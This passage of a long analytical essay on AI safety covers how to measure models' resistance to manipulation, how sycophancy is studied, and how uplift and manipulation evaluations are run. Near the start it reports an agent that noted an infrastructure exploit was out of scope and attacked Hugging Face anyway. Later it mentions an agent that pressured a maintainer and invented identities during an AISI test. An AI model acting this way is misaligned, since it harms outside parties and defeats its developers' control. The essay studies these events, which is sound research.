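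Korzekwa's other reason is that an advanced system could do serious harm during development or testing, before anyone decides whether to release it. A model with internet access can reach other people's computers while its developers are still testing it, whereas a prototype car with faulty brakes doesn't endanger the public until it is on the road.

In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face. Großmann reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called this a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It then continued the attack. The agent evidently recognised that nobody had intended this, which makes it a much clearer failure of intent alignment than a mistake like buying apples. But the agent also mentioned what its peers were doing, so the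 group may have affected its behaviour, although a model's stated reason isn't necessarily the real cause.

The incident supports Korzekwa's warning that public risk begins during development, but it doesn't show that social remedies are useless. Governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs before any germ escapes, and they could treat AI development in the same way. Korzekwa argues against relying only on checks before release, but he thinks such checks may well be part of a good policy.

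### Dividing the work

McDermid and colleagues give both kinds of work a place, with upstream safety for general models and downstream safety for particular uses.

| | Upstream safety | Downstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| How people look for risks | Testing the model's capabilities and trying to make it misbehave | Identifying possible accidents and tracing their causes |
| How they reduce risks | Further training, filters and monitoring | Backup parts, parts that fail in different ways, and very reliable critical components |
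| Main weakness | It leaves out the context of use | Its methods struggle with models as complex as these |

The safeguards a humanoid robot needs depend on where it works. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit how hard it can push. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

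Even an electric motor is hard to assess without knowing how it will be used. One of the paper's authors advised on a motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in other arrangements, and analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The two kinds of work can still inform each other. Upstream research shows that models often fail when conditions differ from those in training. A downstream engineer can then ask, for example, whether differences between French and German road signs would make a self-driving car steer dangerously. McDermid and colleagues propose combining the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Claims about the general model would support claims about its specialised version,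 which would in turn support claims about the whole vehicle.

This division works well when a company builds a product for a known purpose. For example, a maritime authority could review a ship's voyage planner even if a language model did some of the planning. But people also use general models directly, and then there may be no downstream engineer and no stated use. The phishing group got its emails from ChatGPT this way. Mail providers and employers can still protect the recipients, but nobody is responsible for a single safety case that covers the model, the sender and the recipient.

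Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, including McDermid and Habli, agree in *Risk of What?* (2025) that safety engineers should look beyond physical harm when they assess AI. But they warn against including all systemic harm, by which they mean damage to communities or institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or weaker democracy. They cite Lazar and Nelson, who think making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

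Part of the objection is practical. Safety engineers identify a hazard, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Systemic harm can take years to develop and depends on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system, so testing a model's outputs generally won't reveal it.

The other worry is that "safety" would cover almost every bad outcome. Fearnley and colleagues quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. They propose adding only psychological harm, meaning emotional or mental suffering, to the definition of safety. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already defines harm as physical or psychological, and psychologists have ways of measuring psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues would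 put systemic harm under "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safety.

This is a sensible limit for an engineer's job, but it excludes some of the most important kinds of influence. The chatbot that covertly argued against people's political views shifted those views by about one percentage point, apparently without making anyone suffer. If a company did the same to a whole electorate, the main harm would be to the election, so the proposed boundary would exclude it from safety even though a randomised experiment measured the effect. Someone other than the safety engineer would have to be responsible for preventing it.

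### What the words mean

Some of this disagreement disappears once people define their terms. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) favours a broad definition, in which AI safety covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It contrasts this with two narrower views of the field, as mainly concerned with catastrophes caused by future systems and as a branch of safety engineering. The broad definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, but not work with other aims, such as deciding whether a company's power is legitimate or using AI to improve political representation.

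*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly, as avoiding *unintended* harm. Under this definition, the phishing emails seem to be a security problem, because the sender intended the harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on preventing such emails as safety research. Christiano could call the model that wrote them aligned with its user. These statements can all be true together.

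The term "sociotechnical" is just as ambiguous. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of research, found 32 papers that treat alignment as keeping a model within safety constraints. In these papers, the social part is typically a set of harmful prompts and scoring rules. Researchers often take these from existing datasets without checking whether they suit the people who will use the model. Vallor and Luger would probably call this a technical approach.

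Pierucci and Galisai (2026), in *Institutional AI*, use "institution" for something that is partly software. They want to govern groups of AI agents with monitoring, rewards, sanctions and explicit rules, which they describe as a problem of mechanism design, the mathematical study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result. Such a system would be hard to classify as either a social or a technical remedy.

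Großmann also warns that if people call a system misaligned whenever it leads to harm, "misalignment" explains every failure and nobody can test for it. If an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people would reasonably have considered that aligned with their intentions. If Transformers later did great harm, it would be strange to conclude that the AI had been misaligned all along. Großmann criticizes alignment and the reader who replied to Critch was defending it, but they agree that an aligned system can lead to a bad outcome.

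The definitions still have practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts governments consult. A ministry that sets up an "AI safety" team will hire different people depending on which definition it uses.

### Which failures do the most harm

Clear definitions wouldn't settle how much harm each kind of failure does. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Bristow and Thorburn, 2023) suggests that the main real difference between the opposing groups is how likely they think it is that AI will get out of control. This estimate greatly affects priorities. The one-in-a-million chance in Krueger's example meant 8,000 deaths on average, but a one-in-a-hundred chance would mean 80 million. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these figures.

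Events since 2023 have changed part of this argument. Bristow and Thorburn described one group as considering uncontrollable AI a negligible possibility in the foreseeable future. After the Hugging Face breach and the attempt to pressure a software maintainer during AISI's test, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the idea that agents will act against their developers' intentions. However, staff stopped the AISI test, so it was far from a permanent loss of control. These incidents are strong evidence that agents can exceed their instructions but much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction.

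Großmann argues that alignment is "not solvable", partly because computer science has shown that, for some kinds of AI system, no procedure can determine for every system of that kind whether it will behave as specified on all inputs. But these results don't rule out a method that works for a particular system. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals, and recommends more resilient institutions for the rest. But no regulator can guarantee that it will catch every harm either, so the lack of a general guarantee doesn't favour institutions over alignment.

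It is hard to compare technical and social causes by counting past incidents, because many accidents need both. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 60 required both a technical flaw and an organisational mistake, 25 required only a technical flaw, and 15 required only an organisational mistake. Better technology could have prevented 85 of them and better organisation 75, so each side would be right that its own remedy could have prevented most of the incidents. Choosing between the remedies would also require knowing what each one cost and how often it would have worked.

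### Where money and authority go

Kroll and colleagues say their argument is about "jurisdiction", meaning whose expertise should have authority. They object that the people who research, develop and report on AI turn to an unrepresentative technical elite for answers to society's concerns about it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that treating alignment as only an engineering problem ignores who sets a system's objectives and who bears the risk when they fail. These questions about power would remain even if there were a perfect method for aligning a model with its operator.

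An older quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety made the dispute more bitter. AI ethics researchers have concentrated on harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, while many AI safety researchers have concentrated on the danger of losing control of future systems. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many people in AI policy strongly criticised it.

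*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the main complaint from each side. Some in AI ethics argue that speculation about unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. From an engineering point of view, calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for anyone to build into a model.

Roytburg and Miller also examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. About 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields. However, just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether researchers agree.

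Both social and technical problems can be present or future ones, though the dispute encouraged people to associate social problems with the present and technical ones with the future. A sensor that works badly on dark skin is a present technical failure, and Krueger's argument about incentives is a social argument about extinction. Krueger later co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer et al., 2025) with people from both traditions. It reports significant overlap in the outcomes the two sides want.

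One argument for giving more people a say in the design of AI systems comes from technical research. Valenzuela and Harding describe a talk in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied a mathematical result about incomplete goals. Suppose a company has 100 moderators working in three languages, and a system assigns them to minimise complaints in only two. The system will tend to move every moderator to those two languages, so speakers of the third lose the moderators they had. The result assumes that the things different people care about are independent, and some of the audience doubted whether this holds in real systems. Where it does hold, leaving people out of the design is a technical mistake as well as an unfair one.

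Nobody in this dispute rejects the weak form of the thesis, that people can misuse or misjudge a well-behaved model. Some technical researchers also support the moderate form, that no guarantee about a model alone implies safety in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for technical work that excludes policy research, calls technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. Christiano's definition leads to the same conclusion, because a system that tries to do what its operator wants satisfies the definition even if the operator wants something terrible.

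The stronger claim that the social part comes first doesn't follow from either of these. Suppose that a good outcome requires both technical safeguards and institutions to work, and that they work independently with probabilities of 90% and 50%. The chance of a good outcome is then 45%. Raising the institutions' probability by five percentage points increases it to 49.5%, while raising the safeguards' probability by the same amount increases it to 47.5%. If the safeguards were the weaker part, improving them would help more. People who agree that both are necessary can therefore disagree about which to fund first.

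Vallor and Luger, Lazar and Nelson, and Dobbe give good reasons to think that governments and companies have neglected the social part of safety. None of them compares what the same money would achieve if spent on social or on technical work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's opposite view, that everything should wait for a solution to alignment, rests on a probability of extinction that nobody can measure.

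## Manipulation resistance as a property of models and people together

Technical and social work on safety are hard to compare partly because researchers measure their results separately. For example, one researcher counts how often a model gives in to a persuader, while another counts how many users notice a bad answer. Both can affect manipulation resistance, the capacity to withstand manipulation while still responding to good reasons. Manipulation resistance is easiest to define for a model alone.

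### Susceptibility

As a formula, a model's susceptibility is the difference between two rates, the second measured with a matched neutral request:

$$\text{susceptibility} = P(\text{gives way} \mid \text{influence}) - P(\text{gives way} \mid \text{neutral}).$$

In the PNAS study of persuasive prompts, this difference averaged 16 percentage points. The subtraction removes requests the models would have granted anyway.

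The measured effect of pressure on a model depends on which neutral request researchers compare it with. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) put small open models under pressure from someone, such as a manager or customer, who wanted a particular conclusion. They compared the results with two neutral versions. In both, the person favoured no conclusion, but in one the person also encouraged the model to attend to the evidence. Pressure moved Qwen3-8B's choices slightly towards the wanted conclusion when compared with the plainer version (0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1), but seemed to move them away from it when compared with the version that encouraged attention to the evidence (−0.13).

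An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Guo and Cui told Gemma3-12B not to follow pressure, the net effect of pressure on its probability estimates fell by about nine points, but the average size of the changes grew by about seven points because some estimates moved against the pressure. A susceptibility near zero could therefore mean that pressure barely changes a model's estimates, or that it shifts them in both directions and the shifts cancel out.

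Even a model that truly ignores pressure may be undesirable. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) define resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate. This is reasonable for the false claims they tested, but a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score even though nobody could correct it.

### Discrimination

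A better measure is discrimination, the rate at which a model changes its answer for good reasons minus the rate at which it does so for bad ones. Here are three invented models:

| Invented model | Changes for good reasons | Changes for bad reasons | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Compliant | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Selective | 80% | 15% | 65 |

The stubborn model would rank first on a test that used only bad reasons, but it scores the same as the compliant model on discrimination because neither can distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

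Real models come close to all three. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha) introduced a version of this measure called "correction selectivity", and *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) applied it to ten models, most of them small or fairly old. SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, right or wrong, and scored zero. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 4% of wrong suggestions but also only 32% of correct ones. GPT-4o accepted 8% of wrong suggestions and 80% of correct ones, which gave it the highest score, 72 points. Gemma3-4B scored −14 because it accepted wrong suggestions more often than correct ones.

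Two models with almost the same score can behave very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 54, but Haiku accepted nearly all correct suggestions and 48% of wrong ones, while Gemini accepted 59% of correct suggestions and 5% of wrong ones. Suppose a user always disagrees with the model, proposing a wrong answer when the model is right and the correct answer when it is wrong. If both models start out right 90% of the time, Haiku ends up right 57% of the time and Gemini 92%. If they start out right 20% of the time, Haiku ends up right 90% of the time and Gemini 66%. So which model is better depends on how often the model, rather than the user, is right when they disagree.

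In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge whether a model had good reason to change its answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. SycoBench-600 measures something slightly different. Its correct suggestions come with no more support than its wrong ones, so a model can do well by recognising the right answer once someone names it.

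*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to the definition. When a model was right, the user pushed back without evidence, and when it was wrong, it was given a reference note. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 61% of the notes but gave in to 71% of the pushback, so its discrimination score, the first rate minus the second, was −10 points. Qwen3-8B scored 37. All four models tested accepted fewer notes when the same text was presented as the user's opinion.

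### Training models to resist and to accept

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early effort to train models both to resist misleading persuasion and to accept helpful persuasion. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, creating a tree of conversations. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for every correct answer later in its branches. Training then favoured the higher-scoring reply in each pair. For comparison, they also trained models only to resist persuasion.

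Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, with three rounds of persuasion on multiple-choice questions, including some about safety. The table shows the first study's results for Llama-3.1-70B on trivia and the second study's results for Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions.

| Study | Training | Accepts correction | Loses right answer | Discrimination (points) |
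|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | None | 61.5% | 45.5% | 16.0 |
| | Resist only | 13.7% | 49.3% | −35.6 |
| | Balanced | 68.7% | 19.6% | 49.1 |
| Tan and colleagues | None | 71.7% | 94.2% | −22.5 |
| | Resist only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| | Balanced | 70.3% | 14.0% | 56.3 |

Balanced training was much better in both studies, but a test of resistance alone could have hidden this. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested only misinformation, the 70B model trained only to resist looked safer because it adopted 15% of false claims, compared with 23% for the balanced model.

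The same doubt applies to the training that brought GPT-4o mini to 98.6% resistance. The training examples in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* taught models to name the persuasion tactic, call it rhetoric and repeat their original answer. A model could learn from this that anyone who argues with it is wrong.

It's less clear that balanced training teaches a model to weigh reasons. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of a balanced 8B model's decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one alone. The model was mostly comparing how plausible the answers were, which works for trivia it partly knows but could fail when an argument contains new information. In Tan and colleagues' study, balanced training also raised accuracy from 72% to 89% on safety questions before any persuasion, so part of the gain may have come from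 knowing the answers better. On general knowledge questions, the balanced model still abandoned 74% of its right answers.

Later work suggests that resisting pushback and accepting evidence are hard to separate. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pushback on a fact-checking task. It then gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also accepted evidence about 50 points less often. When they trained four models on both skills at once, the skills failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

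Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in more capable models. Claude Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, because it adopted a user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But when the answer came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore favored the source over the user by 6 points, and Sonnet 5 by 20. The difference between the models may be partly due to Opus 5 being more confident in its initial answers. However, telling a model not to be sycophantic also lowered both rates, even though its initial confidence was the same.

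They then looked for a cause inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to giving in to users, and set them to zero. This hardly changed the models' general abilities, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources as well as fewer false claims from users. The two behaviours apparently depend on some of the same weights, so a developer who suppresses one should expect to damage the other unless training specifically protects it.

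### From the model to the system

A model may recognise that a message is untrustworthy and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated tools and 196 false notices, such as fraudulent payment requests, each paired with a legitimate notice. The models first rated how credible a notice was. When they rated a false notice untrustworthy, they still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Leaving out the rating step made harmful actions 15 percentage points more common on average.

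A warning about false notices cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut its legitimate actions from 89% to 48%. Its discrimination, the gap between those two rates, therefore fell from 60 points to 41. With Gemma-2-27B, the warning raised discrimination from 27 points to 40. The people using the system have to decide whether the trade-off with Gemini was worthwhile, which depends on what a fraudulent payment costs compared with an unpaid bill.

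Most systems have further parts, and an invented example shows how these can interact. Suppose that a user half-remembers a doctor allowing more than the maximum dose of a painkiller, and presses a chatbot to agree. Persuasion raises the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommends an unsafe dose by 16 points, the average rise in the PNAS study. A separate filter stops 90% of unsafe recommendations, however they came about. The rise in what gets through is

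$$16 \times (1 - 0.9) = 1.6 \text{ points.}$$

Now suppose that a persuaded chatbot adds "as your doctor advised", which makes the answer look harmless to the filter. If the filter stops only 50% of the extra answers, 8 points get through, five times as many as before. Neither score would change, because the model's susceptibility is still 16 points and the filter would still stop 90% of a standard set of unsafe answers.

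In a worse case, compliance would rise from 35% to 51% and every unsafe answer in the pressured conversations would contain the phrase. The share getting through would then rise from 3.5% to 25.5%. This 22-point increase is larger than the 16-point increase in the model's own compliance.

A user who sees an unsafe answer may not take the dose. If users act on 20% of the unsafe answers they see, the original 1.6 points become 0.32, or about one extra case in 300 conversations. But the phrase that got past the filter may also reassure users. If they act on half of the answers containing it, the 8 points become 4, or one extra case in 25 conversations. Either figure could fall close to zero if users phoned a pharmacist first.

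The nearest real measurements of this kind of dependence come from models working side by side. Nee and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.285 between the errors of seven models, and estimated how many independent models they were worth:

$$\frac{7}{1 + 6 \times 0.285} \approx 2.6.$$

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a 70B model without balanced training discuss questions with a weaker 8B model, and accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model answered first. The models were the same in both orders, so their individual scores could not have predicted the gap. Balanced training of the larger model removed most of it.

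There is less evidence from studies that include people. According to Dewey Labs' newsletter article *why does ai always agree with you*, Princeton researchers gave 557 people a reasoning task with different AI assistants. People with an unbiased assistant found the answer 29.5% of the time, while those with ordinary ChatGPT found it 5.9% of the time, no better than those with a deliberately sycophantic assistant. The outcome depends on the person and the model together, but nobody seems to have checked whether testing each separately would have predicted it.

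We can define discrimination for a whole system, including its people, as how often good reasons change the outcome minus how often bad reasons do. This definition counts outcomes instead of answers.

### Hard cases

Some influence is hard to classify as good or bad. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a team lead who believes a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and who may have records showing that the colleague was overloaded. If the team lead mentions only the deadline, the argument is true but one-sided. The model can ask for the colleague's side, but it can't take into account records it hasn't seen.

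In this case, it would be more informative to compare how far the argument and the full evidence each move the model than to count changed answers. Suppose the argument raises the model's estimate that the delay was deliberate from 20% to 60%, and the records then bring it down to 25%. Leaving out the records accounts for 35 of the 40 points. A manager who talks to the colleague would find the records, so the workplace as a whole can resist an argument that the model can't resist alone.

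Suppose a grieving user asks whether calling an ambulance sooner would have saved their father, and badly wants to hear that it wouldn't have. If an earlier call might have saved him, a model that replies "nothing would have helped" is giving in to the user. The reply "You couldn't have known how serious it was" may be both true and comforting. A measure that counts all warmth as giving in would penalise this second reply too.

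Pulipaka and colleagues score yielding and empathy separately in simulated ten-turn conversations. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced yielding in all eight models but made many of them colder. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the failure rate for yielding fell from 64% to 7%, while the failure rate for empathy rose from 5.5% to 42%. When the instructions also asked for proportionate warmth, the failure rate for yielding fell to 25% and the model did not become colder, though the researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules. Manipulation resistance should therefore apply to what a model claims and recommends rather than to how kindly it speaks.

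The need to look beyond the model is clearest when an expert has a legitimate reason that the model can't verify. To protect a patient, a nurse may ask what dose of a drug is lethal, and a poisoner can send the same words. The model can't tell them apart, so its discrimination between them is zero. Suppose that a hospital login admits 95% of the nurses who ask and 2% of impostors, and that the model answers everyone the login admits and nobody else. The system's discrimination, the difference between those two rates, is then 93 percentage points, with no change to the model's training. Without such a check, as Shapira and colleagues point out, how much weight claimed expertise deserves depends on the stakes and on the role people want the model to play.

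Finally, suppose ten colleagues tell a model that its sales figure is wrong. If they each checked it separately, their agreement is strong evidence, and a model that ignored it would be stubborn. But if they all read the same mistaken email, their agreement is little stronger evidence than one person's word. Under the formula from Nee and colleagues, ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent people.

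A model receives ten messages whether ten colleagues reached a conclusion independently or all copied one source. Fewer people may be enough to sway a small model, since Tan and colleagues found that repeating a wrong answer without any argument worked about as well on open models as elaborate persuasion. Whoever runs the workspace is better placed than the model to notice the copying, or to notice that some of the colleagues don't exist, like the identities an agent invented in the AISI incident.

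### Two objections

One objection is that no neutral standard separates manipulation from fair persuasion, so a discrimination score just reflects its designers' opinions about which reasons are good. This is partly right, because someone has to decide which reasons count as good, and philosophers still disagree about whether a surgeon who mentions only the survival rate is manipulating the patient.

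But many cases aren't in dispute. A model should reject a plainly false claim that comes with no support and accept a reliable correction. Shapira and colleagues found the trade-off even in these cases. People also partly agree about harder conversations. When human raters scored yielding for Pulipaka and colleagues, their agreement was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers can also check how much the disputed cases matter. Suppose a model changes its answer for 80 of 100 good reasons and 20 of 100 bad ones, so its discrimination is 60 points. If ten of the 20 bad reasons it accepted are disputed cases like the surgeon's, counting those ten as good raises the score to $90/110 - 10/90$, or about 71 points. If another model scores between 35 and 45 under the same two standards, the first is better either way. If the ranges overlap, the researchers should report both ranges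 and not claim that either model is better.

A rough distinction may be enough for training as well, even though it isn't neutral. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs made misaligned persuasion, including fabrication, much more common. Rewards that also considered how the model persuaded, together with explicit guidance and a better starting model, could make it both better behaved and more persuasive.

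The other objection is that joint manipulation resistance is only model robustness plus user education under a new name. The objection is correct if separate tests of the model and its users predict what happens when they interact. The dosing example shows that this prediction could fail, but the example is invented, so it isn't evidence that the prediction does fail. The results on speaking order and correlated errors are real, but they concern models, not people.

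For a given product, an experiment could settle whether the effect of pressure on a model's advice is independent of people's tendency to act on bad advice. Suppose pressure raises the rate of bad advice by 10 percentage points for model A and 20 for model B, and in a separate test people act on 30% of bad advice from a standard set. If the two effects are independent, pressure should add 3 points of harmful decisions with model A and 6 with model B. To check this, researchers would have some people pressure each model and others ask neutrally, then compare the decisions the two groups make.

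If the results are close to 3% and 6%, and this holds for other models and groups of users, there is no need for a joint measure. If they are 7% and 4%, model A's bad advice is rarer but much more convincing, and a company that relied on the separate scores would choose the wrong model. Telling 7% from 4% with reasonable confidence would take about 900 people under pressure with each model, even if neutral conversations almost never led to harm. The researchers would also have to test whether users accept good corrections, since users who ignored everything the model said would look perfectly safe.

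A critic could reply that the separate test was poor because people should have judged the answers model A gave after being persuaded, not a standard set. That change may well restore the prediction. The joint experiment would then have shown which separate test to use, and later studies could rely on that test, which takes less work to run, until the model or its users changed.

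## Research and policy that follow from this view

Experiments that study a model and its users together take many people and a lot of time. Researchers have made the most progress with them on misuse, where they aim to measure how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm.

### Experiments with people in the loop

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety tests should directly measure uplift, meaning how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm. Many tests stop once a model produces dangerous material, so they don't show whether a user could have found it with a search engine or would have been able to use it.

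Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three conditions. Some people attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, others attempt it with the AI as well, and the AI also attempts it alone. The uplift ratio is

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}.$$

Suppose 5 out of 100 people complete the task with ordinary tools and 15 out of 100 complete it with a model, so $U = 15/5 = 3$. If the model alone succeeds in 20 out of 100 attempts, people are making it less effective, and the greater danger is that someone will let it work alone. A trial with only the two groups of people would not show this.

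The ratio also doesn't show the success rate without the model. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% has $U = 5$ but adds less than one success per 100 people. A model that raises it from 40% to 80% adds 40 successes per 100 people, yet has $U = 2$. Researchers should therefore report both success rates along with the ratio.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and say it calls for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, though, one lucky participant can produce the same result. Suppose 50 people work with a model and 50 without, and everyone has a 2% chance of success. In about 23% of such trials, somebody with the model would succeed and nobody without it would, so a useless model would appear to have infinite uplift.

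Small trials can also miss real effects. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers often accept 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues advise at least 95% for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as $U = 5$, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want anyone who claims a model is safe to show that any effect is small, not just that the trial failed to detect one.

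Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as the expertise and materials they require, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. This would help, but researchers can't include the most dangerous tasks in the check, so they will still have to judge how well proxy results apply to making a weapon.

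*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large completed trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. The trial had no AI-alone condition, which would have been difficult to arrange because chatbots can't do physical lab work.

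Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). That makes $U$ about 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase, but it can't rule out a doubling. Using the trial's one-sided test, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 95% power would take about 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as the trial had.

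Other results suggest the models helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people with the models were more likely to reach the step. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though that difference could be due to chance. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models typically raised success by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

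Novices gained much more from the models when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which 57 novices answered biology questions or completed coding tasks. The models made them 4.16 times as accurate, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The two trials used different models and tasks, so the laboratory setting doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, novices' accuracy on questions about viruses is evidently a poor measure of their ability to make one.

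Some researchers doubt that "uplift" is the right thing to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the word implies improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a trial should describe how AI changes what people do, instead of testing whether uplift occurred. In that study, the AI confused volunteers by inventing details about the laboratory equipment, which a single uplift ratio would not have shown.

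The case for human trials would be much weaker if cheaper tests could predict their results. Vaccaro and colleagues propose trying to estimate a new model's $U$ from its benchmark scores. If such estimates proved accurate for several new models, most human trials would be unnecessary. The gap between results on screen and in the laboratory suggests that this is still some way off in biology.

### Measuring manipulation before release

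Before releasing a model, companies can also test whether it manipulates people. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September. A model would reach it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still calls this threshold "exploratory".

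The framework doesn't define how large a "substantial" change is, so it is hard to tell which result would show that a model had crossed the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticizes the company for relying on its own judgment with limited external accountability. A published number for "substantial" would at least let outsiders compare the company's judgment with the data.

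Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with human participants in nine studies and counted manipulative cues. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked to a model instructed to manipulate them towards a hidden goal. A second group talked to a model that had the same sort of goal but was told not to deceive them and was not told to manipulate them. A third group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then gave participants chances to act, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

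On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. The instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change the model's effect on people. On investments, however, the instructions made the model better at strengthening views participants already leaned towards. On supplements, the model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening such views. A developer who tested only one subject could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other two.

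The number of cues didn't predict the effect on people, so Google couldn't rely on transcripts alone and needed the human studies. Those studies would be much less useful if people who gave up a small bonus in an experiment behaved differently with their savings, which researchers can't test directly without risking real harm.

The UK's AISI has worked on a larger scale, with studies of nearly 100,000 people. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes these studies and compares five methods, from cheapest to most expensive: refusal tests, conversations with simulated users, attacks by experts, monitoring of real use, and randomised trials with people. The first two are cheap enough to repeat often, but they measure only what the model does. The effect on a person also depends on who that person is, how long they use the model and what they use it for.

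In one AISI trial, 3,500 people talked for a month to models that encouraged a closer or more distant relationship with them. Over time, people wanted the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. No test of a single conversation could have detected this change, which is another reason not to train models on how users feel right after a reply. But if month-long trials generally ranked models in the same order as short ones, their extra cost would be hard to justify.

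As of late October 2026, AISI's latest blog post labelled "Human Influence" was from June. It introduced a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Most of the institute's later posts are about cyberattacks, AI agents and testing methods, though the blog is only a rough guide to the institute's work.

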